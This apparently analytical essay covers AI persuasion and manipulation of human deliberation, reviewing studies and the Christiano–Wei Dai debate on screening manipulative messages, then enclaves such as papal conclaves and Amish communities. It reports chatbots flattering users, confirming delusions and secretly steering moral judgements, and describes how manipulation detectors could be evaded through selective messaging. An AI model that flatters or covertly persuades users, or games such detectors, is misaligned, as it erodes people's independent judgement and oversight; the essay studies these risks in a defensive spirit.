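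The polls are not a perfect standard either. Someone has to decide what goes into the briefing materials, and all the participants in both parts of the comparison were American. If an AI gave people better information than the organisers had, it might move them away from the poll result and so seem harmful. There is also no poll on whether to fill other star systems with people.

All six models changed participants' opinions in much the same way, even though participants liked some models far more than others. This makes it less likely that one popular model is shifting its users' opinions in an unusual direction without their noticing. It also means that someone could consult several chatbots, find that they agree, and still miss a bias they share.

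### Taking moral advice from a machine

Policy opinions depend heavily on facts, which an AI can supply in large numbers. Moral questions are closer to what Alice and Bob are arguing about, and on these an adviser may sway people without giving any reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this in Britain with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The results are out of date as a measure of AI's abilities, but we can still learn something from the experiments about how people take advice.

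In the first experiment, 189 people read AI-written advice about six dilemmas. In one, someone had promised to sell his uncle a laptop for $200 and then found that he could get $300 online. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Participants considered the philosopher more trustworthy and reliable, but the advice had about the same influence in both groups.

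In the second experiment, some of the 490 participants first saw the AI give absurd answers to other questions. For example, it told one person whose teammates were not doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this adviser very poorly. Yet its later, sensible-looking advice on the laptop or a similar dilemma changed their judgements about as much as advice from an AI that had been useful all along.

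In the last experiment, the AI told 663 people to choose the selfish option and gave good reasons, ridiculous reasons, or only a neutral summary of the situation. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards selfishness on a 100-point scale, and adding good reasons made no detectable difference. Ridiculous reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and resent a low price, moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept advice when it "seems good enough", without judging for themselves whether the reasons are sound.

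Maynard offers a hypothesis that would help explain this. He argues that people constantly check what they hear for reasons to doubt it, and tend to accept it if they find none. A person who speaks fluently about a hard subject has usually thought about it, and a person who is patient and kind usually cares. An AI can easily be fluent and patient, so neither quality is much evidence that it deserves trust. Maynard reports no new experiment, but if he is right, even a well-meaning adviser could make Alice less careful.

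Other results conflict with those of Landes and colleagues. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that moral recommendations from an AI swayed people about as much as social pressure from other people did, but only when the AI explained its recommendations. How much the reasons matter is therefore unsettled. This matters to Alice, who would probably endorse being moved by a good reason, but not being moved merely because an AI had taken a side.

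It is also unclear how long a chatbot's influence on moral judgements lasts. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to make their judgements either stricter or more lenient. They did not notice that it was trying to persuade them. Their judgements moved by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, and the effect was even larger two weeks later. The effects are very large, the sample is very small, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that changes in political opinions faded, so other researchers need to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

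People can change their rating of a short story about right and wrong without changing the principles they live by. A person might decide that it is fine to sell the laptop online and still believe in keeping promises. None of these experiments followed people over years as they worked out a moral view, defended it to others and revised it.

### When people ask to be steered

In these experiments, someone else chose which way to push the participants, but outside the laboratory people often seek out influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgement with the AI's, or lead her to act against her own values.

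About 1 conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because the AI confirmed someone's delusion that the government was persecuting him. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these daily. The rates for moral judgements and actions were lower, but still above 1 in 10,000. Less severe problems were much more common in some areas. Around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort beliefs, moral judgements or actions.

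False stories usually started with a belief the user already held, and seldom with the AI. The AI agreed with the belief, and the user came back with a more elaborate version. When users asked about partners or relatives, the AI called those people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do. Some users sent messages the AI had written and regretted it because the words did not feel like their own.

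Users gave these conversations more approval than average. A company that trains its chatbot to please people may therefore unintentionally make the problem worse, and competition for users encourages such training. The effects can reach other people too. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering advice weakened people's intentions to act for others' benefit.

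Sharma and colleagues could usually tell only that a conversation might do harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, they found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs, and they found no clear case of distorted values. But they could detect distorted values only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. A user whose values an AI had successfully changed would see no harm to report, so the method would miss this kind of manipulation. Two of the four authors worked for Anthropic, and Anthropic's models rated the conversations. Those ratings were nearly always within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

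AI systems can wear users down by persistently defending an answer, as well as sway them with flattery. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 business consultants who used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to decide which of a company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its answer, it gave them more statistics, then apologies and flattery, but kept to its conclusion. The study tested an older model, and Walsh mentions no comparison with a human adviser. Still, it suggests that users should not rely on questioning an AI to find out whether it is right.

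### Groups, and systems far abler than people

Most of these studies look at one person talking to one machine, whereas Alice deliberates with Bob and many others. Some researchers have started to study groups. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants used an AI to reflect on a policy before discussing it together. Their average opinion changed no more than that of people who had prepared in other ways. But during the discussion, the gap between each group's most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points, compared with 0.37 in the control groups. We can't tell from the size of this change whether they understood each other better or lost some of the disagreement that Alice needs from Bob.

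People may also become less wary of AI as more of those around them are machines. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups with different proportions of people and AI agents talked in pairs over 40 rounds until they settled on a shared description. People were less willing to take up suggestions from partners they thought were AI, but this reluctance weakened in groups with a high proportion of agents. Agreeing on a description is less contentious than deciding who should own the galaxy, and nobody has yet studied a community that argues for years while every member has their own persuasive AI.

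No experiment can yet measure how well a system far more capable than people would persuade them. The AI that beat the champion debaters relied on speed and quantity. If AI has no other advantage, its lead may soon level off, because people can read only so much. Christiano feared a different kind of ability, searching through every possible argument for the one that works. Hackenburg and colleagues could not test this, because their AI had only about 15 minutes with a stranger. Bob's AI might have read everything Alice ever wrote, and could spend years learning which arguments persuade her.

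## Could a person's own AI screen out manipulation?

Bob's AI may spend years working out what persuades Alice, but Alice's own AI could read her incoming messages before she does, block some, attach warnings to others and pass on the rest. If this screening worked, Alice could keep talking to Bob without having to guess which of his remarks an AI had designed to persuade her.

Christiano and Wei Dai argued about this in 2021, in the comments under Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. In the story, AIs run factories, armies and investments that people no longer understand, and people judge the machines by their results. Wei Dai asked what stopped people from going collectively insane as nations, political factions and individuals aimed AI-written propaganda at each other. Christiano answered that by the time AI could cause this kind of trouble, other AIs would be keeping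 hostile messages away from most people. Wei Dai could see only one way to do that, retreating into a bubble of trusted people and machines and blocking everyone else, but Christiano had something less drastic in mind.

### Deposits and liability

Much of Christiano's defence consists of leaving messages unread. He expects people to receive far more messages than they do now and to ignore most of those from strangers. Attackers usually can't force anyone to read something. He compares messages to bullets, which most people rarely encounter because someone polices the places where they live.

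People who want Alice's attention would normally have to leave a deposit or accept legal liability for any harm she would recognise on reflection. Her AI then wouldn't have to catch every trick in time. For example, if someone exposes one in twenty of Bob's manipulative messages and he forfeits £1,000 each time, each message costs him £50 on average. That would deter most advertisers, but perhaps not a rival who hoped to redirect a fortune. Someone also has to notice the harm, and if the manipulation worked, Alice may never complain.

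Christiano expects some people to be much more careful than others, as they are with computer security. The most easily manipulated people would "drop out" of the struggle to influence the future for a while, though he expects many to return, for instance through states that still cared about their welfare. He suspects the whole problem may be too hard for civilisation to cope with, even though it doesn't seem especially hard in principle.

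### Is a trick as easy to spot as to design?

For the messages that do get through, Christiano wants an AI to tell Alice what effect each one is meant to have. He argues that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as composing it. Suppose Bob's AI writes a thousand drafts, predicts how Alice would respond to each, and sends the one most likely to make her commit to settling space. An equally able AI on her side can make the same prediction about that message. If it concludes that the message would probably persuade her for a reason she wouldn't endorse, it can step in before she reads it.

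How a person's AI should step in depends on the kind of manipulation. If Bob tells her something false, or something true that will lead her to a false conclusion, her AI can explain the mistake. If he threatens her, it can help her follow whatever policy on threats she prefers.

This argument requires Alice's AI to be about as capable as Bob's, so it fails if she falls far behind in the competition. Her AI also has to guard against every possible approach, while his needs only one that works. Christiano accepts this is a serious disadvantage but thinks defenders have advantages of their own, such as being able to require deposits.

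Bob's AI only has to predict that a message will change Alice's mind, while her AI has to make the same prediction and also judge whether the change would be good. A sound argument and a clever trick might each raise the chance that she agrees with Bob from 20 to 60 per cent, so the prediction alone can't distinguish them. Christiano's claim is convincing about the prediction, but it doesn't show that the judgement is equally easy.

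A person's AI could screen messages by judging the methods they use. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits their biases or misrepresents information in ways that damage their decision-making. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", giving the example of a fitness coach who tells a client about the proven benefits of exercise and also shames him about his body. A screening AI could remove the insult and leave the evidence. But they also warn that long conversations let an AI persuade someone in small and sometimes unnoticeable steps. In that case, there may be no single message to remove.

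### Why Bob can't steer a well-informed AI

Christiano used a simple model to explain how an AI could resist influence even if Alice couldn't. It has three quantities:

- X is the judgement Alice would reach after ideal deliberation.
- X' is the judgement she actually reaches, after all the conversations and distractions of real life.
- X'' is her AI's best estimate of X, which it uses to decide what to do.

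For example, X could be the percentage of Alice's resources that she would ideally spend on settling space. Bob sends her a message, M, to distort X', hoping that this will also change X''. Christiano claims that if Alice's AI knows everything Bob knows, M cannot push X'' in a direction that Bob can predict.

The reason is that the AI's estimate is an average of the values X might have, weighted by how likely each is given what the AI knows. If the AI could already tell that new evidence would, on average, raise its estimate from 40 to 50, it should have raised the estimate to 50 already. Let I stand for everything the AI knows before the message arrives, including everything Bob knows. Then

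E[X'' | I, M] = E[ E[X | I, M, X'] | I, M ] = E[X | I, M] = E[X | I].

The first step replaces X'' with its definition, the AI's average for X once it has seen both the message and Alice's reaction. The second uses the rule that updated estimates average out to the estimate before the update. The third holds because Bob chose the message using only information the AI already had, so the AI learns nothing new about X from the choice. The final term doesn't contain M. X'' may still rise or fall after Alice reads the message, but Bob can't know which beforehand.

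For example, Alice's AI might first estimate X at 40 per cent, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 10 points. Alice's own conclusions also usually differ from X by about 10 points, so if she says 60 per cent, the AI gives equal weight to her answer and its earlier estimate, and arrives at 50.

Bob then shows her a film that raises people's answers by 20 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 because some viewers are more impressionable than others. This time Alice says 80. Her AI subtracts the 20 points, which leaves 60 as before. But it can't tell how impressionable she was, so her answer is now much weaker evidence. If all the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the AI should give the corrected answer a weight of one sixth, which puts its estimate at about 43. On average, the film doesn't move the AI's estimate.

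Alice has still lost something, because her answer now counts for a third as much as it did. Christiano notes that a message that predictably changes X' makes X' less informative about X. Bob therefore can't steer her AI, but he can give it good reason to put less weight on her answer. That may be enough for him if he likes the AI's current estimate and fears that she is about to change her mind.

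The model also protects the AI's decisions better than it protects Alice's beliefs. After the film, she wants to spend 80 per cent of her resources on space, while her AI thinks she would ideally spend 43 per cent. The AI still has to choose between obeying a wish that Bob planted and overruling her. Christiano acknowledges that an AI deferring to its user is quite different from it treating her judgement as evidence, and that nobody has defined the ideal deliberation that X depends on.

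### The best of ten messages

Bob's AI could avoid obvious tricks by sending only messages that an honest person might have written. Christiano imagines an attacker that drafts several plausible messages and always sends the one that most favours its preferred conclusion, so that each message looks natural but the effects add up.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from Christiano. Bob's AI writes ten natural messages each time and sends the most favourable one. Each message would push Alice towards or away from settling space by a random amount drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). If Bob sent one of the ten at random, the pushes would tend to cancel out over time. Sending the most favourable of the ten gives an average push of about 1.54.

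| Messages sent | Average total push, best of ten | Standard deviation of an honest total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 30.8 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 153.9 | 10.0 |

Alice's AI can learn little from the first message. By the fourth, the total is so high that an honest series would reach it only about once in a thousand times. After twenty, it is nearly seven standard deviations above the average for an honest series, too far to plausibly be luck. Christiano expects the defender to notice such a pattern and treat the next message that pushes the same way as more harmful than it would otherwise seem.

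Bob could make the pattern harder to notice by selecting less aggressively. The total for an honest series of 10,000 messages has a standard deviation of 100. To keep his total within two standard deviations of zero, Bob would have to limit the average push to 0.02, for a total of 200. A single correspondent who selects this cautiously therefore can't gain much more than he might have gained by luck.

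A hundred correspondents could do far more if they worked together. Each could stay below the limit, so none looked suspicious alone, while their combined push was twenty times what chance would usually produce. Alice's AI could detect this by adding up the pushes from everyone she talks to. But a hundred honest people who had found good reasons to settle space would produce the same pattern.

### Evidence that only Bob has

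The illustration assumes that honest messages average out to zero, but they won't if the case for settling space is strong. An honest Bob's messages might also push Alice by 1.54 on average, and twenty of them would add up to the same 31. Her AI could tell that every message favoured his conclusion, but it couldn't tell whether he had thrown away nine others that didn't.

Christiano recognises that a capable defender can tell which of two messages pushes harder towards a conclusion, but may not know whether sound deliberation would push the same way. He thinks this problem can arise only when the right answer depends on something that other people know and Alice and her AI don't, or when Alice wants her AI to defer to a process that involves those people. If Alice's AI knew everything Bob knew, it could work out what he would honestly say and compare that with his actual message.

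Suppose Bob has spent ten years in a religious community and tells Alice about the kindest thing he saw there. The story is true, and her AI may be able to confirm it. But the AI has no record of what else he saw, so it can't tell whether such kindness was typical or rare.

I think this concession weakens the defence a great deal. The more Alice has to learn from Bob, the worse screening works. Her AI could assume he always picks his best example and discount his stories accordingly. But it would then discount them even if he were being honest, which would give him a reason to start picking his best examples just to get a fair hearing.

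### Learning from manipulation with known answers

Even when Alice's AI has all the relevant facts, it still has to learn to recognize manipulation. Davidson (2023), in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, proposed training AIs to manipulate people in a secure setting so that other AIs could study how they did it. His main concern was misaligned AI that might manipulate its supervisors, but much of his method could also protect Alice from Bob.

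*Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022), a draft of the proposal, describes three kinds of AI. A persuader tries to convince people of statements researchers already know to be true or false, perhaps about science or history. An analyser studies the conversations and describes the persuader's techniques in terms people can understand. A detector then learns to recognise these techniques, and people check a random sample of its work. The persuader tries again on people who have the detector's help, and the cycle repeats until no new techniques appear.

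Davidson also asks which techniques help truth more than falsehood. He calls a technique symmetric if it works about equally well for both, and asymmetric if it works much better for the truth. A frightening story might be symmetric, while a chain of deductive reasoning should be easier to follow to a true conclusion than to a false one. Alice might allow asymmetric techniques even in messages from people she didn't trust.

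To keep the detector ahead, developers would repeat the process with each new generation of AI. They would release only models that hadn't gone through the manipulation training, while the detector would already be trained to recognise what those models might try. This could work if responsible companies controlled all the AIs. But Bob, who is competing with Alice, could train a persuader of his own, and if he got hold of her detector, he could practise against it until his messages passed.

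Davidson acknowledges other limits. The method wouldn't work for superintelligent AI, and people may be unable to understand some techniques. In real conversations, an AI might also use a technique that it never showed in the tests. The research could be dangerous if its results leaked before the defences were ready. One reader of the proposal doubted that anyone could teach the public to resist the techniques without revealing how to use them.

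The detectors would also miss some omissions. An AI could undermine a group by never saying anything good about it, and no single message would contain anything to detect, just as none did when Bob sent the best of ten. Davidson suggests looking for a pattern across many messages by measuring how favourably the AI talks about different groups on average. This has the same weakness, since one group may really deserve less praise.

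El-Sayed and colleagues suggest some simpler methods, including asking a general-purpose language model to label manipulative text or training it further for the task, but they leave implementation to later work. Counting manipulative tactics, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* did, is useful for a screening AI, but an argument with no recognisable tactics can still be unsound.

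### Mistakes that neither side can see

Wei Dai asked Davidson whether his method would work in philosophy, where nobody has a list of statements known to be true or false. He had raised a similar objection with Christiano two years earlier. He feared an attack that would look like a normal conversation about philosophy or what people ought to do, but that an AI had optimised to lead to a particular conclusion. The attack might rely on a false philosophical claim that neither Christiano nor his AI could recognise as false.

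Wei Dai thought that a defender could reliably find such errors only by solving metaphilosophy, that is, by learning which kinds of reasoning lead to true philosophical conclusions. Alice's AI could check a claim about the cost of spacecraft, but it has no comparable way to check whether creating a happy person is good for that person, or whether a trillion such people would justify a great deal of suffering.

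Christiano's model is somewhat reassuring because Bob's AI can't use secret knowledge of the truth to mislead Alice if it doesn't know the right answer either. But to manipulate her, it only needs to learn which arguments make her agree with Bob, and it can do that by observing her. Alice's AI may see exactly what Bob's AI is doing and still not know whether agreeing with Bob would be a mistake.

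Alice's AI could at least warn her how Bob chose the argument, for example by telling her that people like her find this version hardest to resist. That would be useful to know even if the AI couldn't say what was wrong with the argument. Alice could ask for the best reply, or come back to the argument when it was less fresh in her mind. She could also ask Bob how many other arguments his AI had tried, although he might refuse to say. These precautions would make it harder to rush her into a decision, but they wouldn't reveal an error that nobody yet understood.

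*Risks from AI persuasion*, which draws heavily on the ideas of the researcher Carl Shulman, supports Wei Dai's concern. It suggests that the greater danger may come after people have solved alignment in a narrow sense but still aren't "philosophically competent" enough to stop persuasion from damaging their reflection. It also suggests that this damage may not be easy to inflict, because evolution should have left people without simple weaknesses that any untrusted stranger could exploit. This is less reassuring about a screening AI, which Alice would have to trust for it to be useful. Anyone who corrupted it would have a better chance of misleading her than a stranger would.

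### Changing your mind under suspicion

During the exchange, Wei Dai considered how an automated filter might work. He suggested that Christiano's AI might model what the real Wei Dai would naturally say and flag anything unusual as a sign that someone else's AI had compromised him. But people change their minds, so the AI would also have to predict how his views might develop.

Suppose he then came to an unexpected conclusion and wanted to tell Christiano. His own AI might warn him that the message would look suspicious to Christiano's AI and make it more likely to block him in future, so he might keep quiet. If many people did the same, moral progress would depend more on what the filters predicted people would think than on what they actually thought.

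For example, suppose a filter had been trained on what slave owners usually said in 1750. If one of them had announced that slavery was wrong, the filter would have flagged the statement as highly suspicious, even though it was what his friends most needed to hear from him.

Accurate filters could still silence many honest people, because most messages are probably honest. Suppose one message in a thousand is manipulative, and a filter catches 99 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. About ten of every eleven flagged messages would be honest. Adding a warning to flagged messages would do less harm than blocking them, but people who kept seeing mistaken warnings would learn to ignore them. Similarly, in Christiano's story, people train AI watchdogs to alert them to danger, but eventually they can't tell the real alarms from the bogus ones and become numb to them.

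Christiano replied that he would rather have the AI examine a message's likely effects than guess whether its sender was malicious or compromised. The former slave owner's friends would then hear him if his reasons were good, even if they sounded unlike him. This rule is better when the AI can assess the reasons. But Christiano agreed that in philosophical conversation his method would look much like Wei Dai's, because the AI would have to notice that someone's messages kept pushing in a surprising direction. He still thought the AI could object to flaws in the arguments without declaring the speaker corrupt.

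Wei Dai worried most that people might be unable to repair a bad filter. If Bob tells Alice that her AI is too suspicious of a certain kind of argument, he may be right and trying to help, or he may be trying to get a manipulative argument past it. If the AI already distrusts Bob, it will probably distrust this advice too, and Alice may never hear the criticism that would have led her to change its settings. A mistake in the early filters could therefore become locked in, even if everyone wanted to fix it.

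### Saving moral argument for later

Christiano responded to much of this by saying that people could wait. He said he had been thinking of people who needed protection while going about their ordinary business, whereas Wei Dai was describing people trying to answer hard moral questions together when some of them might be saboteurs. The events in the story take very little calendar time, and Christiano hoped to postpone most moral deliberation until after the singularity, the point at which accelerating technological change transforms the world. Until then, Alice could tell her AI not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good, and to rely on carefully chosen information for any new moral progress.

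This would make screening much easier. For now, Alice's AI would have to stop Bob from frightening her or tricking her out of her property, but it wouldn't have to decide which of them was right about happiness. They could resume that argument later, once there was no risk of someone seizing the solar system in the meantime.

Christiano divided the remaining problem into two questions. The one that worried him more was whether people would stop deliberating together about morality during the dangerous period, or would keep arguing online and tell their AIs not to protect them. The other was whether communities could learn to trust each other again afterwards.

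He had reason to be. People argue about right and wrong when they vote, raise children or decide what to forgive, and few would postpone those arguments to a future age because a machine advised it. The delay might also be long. Christiano guessed that the world would take between 3 and 30 years to go from "kind of weird" to the singularity, and his story assumes about 3. A family might put off a difficult conversation for three years, but over thirty years a new generation would grow up and have to form its moral views during the delay.

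Waiting also requires Alice's AI to protect her present values, and Wei Dai warned that it might be unable to tell "value drift" from philosophical progress. The protection may do her little harm if she can easily cancel it later. But by then Bob's AI will probably be better at persuasion, and Alice will still need a way to tell whether Bob is arguing in good faith.

Wei Dai returned to this problem in a comment on Christiano's proposal for decoupling. He feared that persuasion might become so powerful that people would no longer dare to deliberate with anyone they didn't already trust. Small groups whose members trusted each other highly could keep deliberating, but they would have no way to convince the rest of the world that what they had learned was not another attempt at manipulation.

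## What would a community with little or no AI look like?

People who trust one another could move their discussions somewhere AI cannot easily reach. They would form an enclave, meaning a community that excludes or limits AI and outside influence so that its members can deliberate. Alice might join one with a few thousand other people while her AI stays outside, trading for her and guarding her property.

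Christiano hopes for something similar on a larger scale. He expects technology to transform the economy within decades, but he would like many of the people alive today to keep living recognisably human lives. They would change faster than people used to, but never faster than they could cope with. They would accept some of what technology offers, such as less hunger and sickness, and avoid what they cannot understand. He admits that this may not be the best life available, but he favours it because the moral change people know and trust comes from talking, gradually adjusting norms and raising new generations. Alice might be able to make herself much more intelligent, but she could delay that, or do it in small steps and check whether she still trusted the result.

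Wei Dai replied that it is unclear how many people would choose to isolate their deliberation from new technology. Those who did would also have to decide how much AI to allow.

### Four places to draw the line

The strictest enclave would have no AI. Some religious communities already have such a rule. According to The Forward's *There is no Hasidic ban on tech*, more than a dozen rabbis of the Skverer sect, a small group of strictly Orthodox Jews, told their followers to avoid all artificial intelligence. Members of such an enclave would still bring in beliefs they had formed while talking to AI for years. They would also know what they were missing. If only doctors outside could cure a child's illness, her parents would have a powerful reason to leave.

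A second kind of enclave lets AI grow food, treat illness and provide defence, but keeps it out of debates. This is closest to Christiano's picture. AI still has some influence on people's views, because an AI doctor talks to patients when they are frightened, and advice about treatment can easily turn into advice about how to live.

A community could reduce this influence by restricting the form of contact instead of the subject. Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* reports that rabbis of the Gur dynasty, another Hasidic group, have forbidden their followers any "dialogue" with AI, even for work. They allow some tools that only produce an output, such as a picture, under supervision. Members can follow this rule without judging whether a conversation has reached a forbidden subject. But one-way messages can persuade too. GPT-4o's fixed messages had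 about 70 per cent as much effect as its conversations.

AI could also serve as a record-keeper or translator. An enclave that deliberated for generations would produce more minutes than anyone could read. Suppose Alice asks what earlier members thought about creating new people, and the AI finds 300 speeches and shows her ten. It can influence her through its choice of speeches without altering a word, and she can't compare those ten with speeches she never sees. Translation is easier to check, because bilingual members can compare samples with the originals.

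The most permissive enclave lets AI join the discussion. The AI might raise objections nobody else had thought of, but it would also bring back the dangers of persuasion that led people to form the enclave. Members could at least make it write as briefly and slowly as they do. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, those limits were enough to remove AI's advantage over coached debaters. Members could also limit it to answering questions, though they would still have to decide what form its answers should take.

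### Who chooses the news?

An enclave with no AI inside would probably still need AI outside to protect it. Its members could not defend themselves against weapons and diseases designed by machines, and they would need something to block Bob's messages. Whatever guards the boundary would also have to decide what members hear about the world.

If the community's guard tells members nothing about outside events, they may spend years on a question that those events have already settled, and they will not find out if someone has corrupted the guard. If the guard chooses which news to pass on, it can steer them by what it leaves out. Members who wanted to avoid learning who was winning the competition, so that they could bargain fairly, would need an especially selective guard.

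Members of the community could reduce the guard's discretion over which outside reports reach them by setting a rule before they entered. For example, they might receive twenty reports a year, drawn at random from everything published outside. Nobody could then slant the selection, but if only one of 10,000 reports mattered, members would have a 0.2 per cent chance of seeing it. They would also need an exception for emergencies, and whoever declared the emergencies could still influence what members thought about and when.

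### Two days in the Sistine Chapel

The Catholic Church strictly secludes its cardinals when they meet in a conclave to elect a pope. Pope John Paul II set out the rules in *Universi Dominici Gregis* (1996), and Benedict XVI amended some of them in *Normas Nonnullas* (2013).

During a papal election, the cardinals may not read newspapers, listen to the radio or watch television. They may not write to or speak with outsiders, except for grave and urgent reasons that a small committee of cardinals has confirmed. Anyone else who meets a cardinal in the Vatican must not talk to him. Priests may enter to hear confessions, as may two doctors and people who cook and clean. Senior cardinals approve these helpers beforehand, and each helper swears an oath of secrecy. Since 2013, the oath has named automatic excommunication as the penalty for breaking it.

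Other rules deal with influence the cardinals might bring in themselves. Cardinals may not convey a government's veto of a candidate, and any promise to vote for someone is void. Once inside, they cannot change the essential procedures even if they all agree. An enclave might want a similar rule, so that someone who had persuaded every member still couldn't make them open the doors. But the rule would also stop members from correcting a mistake in the original design.

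The Church also keeps running without drawing the cardinals back into its business. Each cardinal has to arrange his urgent affairs before the election so that nobody needs to consult him during it. If a serious or disputed matter can wait, officials leave it to the next pope. Otherwise, they settle it provisionally. Alice's AI would have to do much the same, but for years and while competing with other AIs.

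The Vatican added electronic defences when 133 cardinals met in May 2025 to choose a successor to Pope Francis. CatholicPhilly's *As conclave begins, it's business as usual at the Vatican, sort of* (2025) quotes an official notice that mobile phone transmitters in Vatican City would be switched off at 3 p.m. on 7 May. The city has only two mobile phone sites, both belonging to Italian operators, according to Ara's *Why couldn't the conclave be hacked?* (2025). Technicians also installed jammers, which drown out phone signals with radio noise, in the Sistine Chapel and the cardinals' residence. They searched both for hidden microphones and cameras, and covered the windows to block drones, satellites and laser listening devices.

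Reports differ on how officials dealt with the cardinals' own phones. Ara cites a Vatican spokesman who said officials would trust the cardinals to leave their devices in their rooms and would not search them, whereas CatholicPhilly reported that technicians confiscated the phones. According to a book by two Vatican correspondents, described in Interaksyon's *Cardinal found with phone during secret conclave to elect Pope Leo* (2026), security staff still detected an active mobile connection as the cardinals prepared for their first vote. One of the older cardinals then found a phone in his pocket and handed it over. The book does not suggest he had kept it on purpose.

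This was probably harmless, and the staff caught it quickly. But it happened on the first day, among 133 people who had all sworn to follow the rules. An enclave of thousands would have to expect many such lapses over the years, and some would be deliberate.

The same book revealed how many votes the leading candidates had received, based on interviews with cardinals who had been sworn to secrecy. By then the election was long over. A leak from an enclave that was still deliberating would do more harm, because Bob's AI could learn which arguments had persuaded which members and use this to write its next message.

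A conclave is also much easier to protect than a long deliberation. The cardinals chose Leo XIV on the fourth ballot, after two days. They had one question, who should be pope, and they could discuss it freely in the weeks before the election, while they could still read the press. Being cut off for two days does little harm if people already know most of what they need. Alice's community would face new questions every year, some about things that did not exist when its members went in.

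### How Amish churches vet technology

Amish communities show how people can limit technology for generations. The Amish are Christians in North America known for travelling by horse and buggy. They have few absolute bans and no central authority. The historian Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand* that each church district, usually 16 to 20 households, makes its own decisions. Members review their rules twice a year, and every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. A bishop can slow a change but cannot decide the matter himself.

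The Amish care less about whether a device is useful than about what it will do to the community. In the early 1900s, Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones at home. Gossip over the lines led to quarrels, so in 1910 the families disconnected their phones together. They still needed to make some calls, so they began to share telephone booths at the ends of farm lanes. The Amish also distinguish between using something and owning it, so a man may hire a driver but not buy a car. The rules are usually strictest in schools, somewhat looser in homes and loosest at distant work sites.

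The Amish had more trouble deciding how to treat mobile phones. Amish builders began to use them in the early 1990s because new houses had no telephone lines yet, and others gradually came to see them as another kind of business telephone. Then phones gained cameras and internet access. One Amish businessman told young people in 2014 that the problem was privacy, because when a person is alone with a phone, the community can no longer see her choices or help her make them. His objection applies at least as well to a private conversation with an AI.

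Some communities have redesigned technology so that others can see it being used. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, the media researcher Ems describes a "black-box phone" that connects an ordinary handset to the mobile network. It is awkward to carry, runs on power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter, and has no texting or internet. A building crew shares it, and everyone nearby can hear the call. An enclave could treat AI the same way by putting one terminal in a public room, where members would ask questions aloud and hear the answers together. This would make it harder for an AI to tell each person something different, though its answers could still be false.

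The rules still depend on people following them. Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones even though their churches forbade them. She does not see this as simple hypocrisy, because members and leaders constantly negotiate what counts as proper use. But in an enclave meant to keep out AI persuasion, one private exception might be enough to let it in.

Some Amish businesses have now adopted AI. Futurism's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* summarises a *New York Magazine* report on Holmes County, Ohio, where some men use ChatGPT to write emails and draft contracts. They go online through filters and almost entirely at work. A historian's estimates imply that less than 5 per cent of the county's Amish had tried AI, since less than half were online and under a tenth of those had tried it. The owner of a metal-fabrication company said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine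 and voicemail. Competition had influenced what technology his community allowed. The separation between work and home was also imperfect, since one user, a minister, had ChatGPT write a Valentine's note to his wife.

AI may also change too quickly for people to vet it one product at a time. Front Porch Republic's *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country* (2026) compares this to a community that is still discussing hooks and eyes when someone invents a fastener that does everything, and suggests that people might have to decide about fasteners in general. A broad rule would also cover AI that arrives through devices a community has already approved. The Nation's *The Jewish Case Against AI* quotes the leader of the Satmar Hasidim warning that people can now reach AI even on a "kosher" phone, a restricted model meant to block the internet.

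The Amish can also watch what a new device does to their neighbours before deciding whether to accept it, an advantage that an enclave might lack. This works when the harm is easy to see from outside and the neighbours aren't trying to change anyone's mind. If AI slowly altered the neighbours' values, they might still seem content, and the people watching might conclude that AI was safe.

Above all, the Amish live in a country that tolerates them. Their churches forbid military service, so other people defend the land they farm. Courts protect their property, and hospitals and customers are close by. They also have little that a powerful outsider would want, so no Amish church has had to keep out someone with as much to gain from converting its members as Bob might have with Alice's enclave. The enclave might control a fortune or help decide what happens to other star systems, which would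 make its members' opinions much more valuable to him.

### Living apart and meeting again

Communities will probably draw their boundaries in different places. Christiano suggests that Alice and Bob could split up and deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time. They could still trade or settle property disputes, and if they had to talk, they could do so only in controlled settings. But he thinks they could not genuinely learn from each other while apart.

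He also suggests that people agree not to race ahead of one another or use certain kinds of manipulation. A whole society could adopt these norms, or it could divide into communities with their own agreements. If people begin to suspect that someone is manipulating the arrangements to gain power, he would want them to agree fairly early, presumably while they still trust one another enough for an agreement to be credible.

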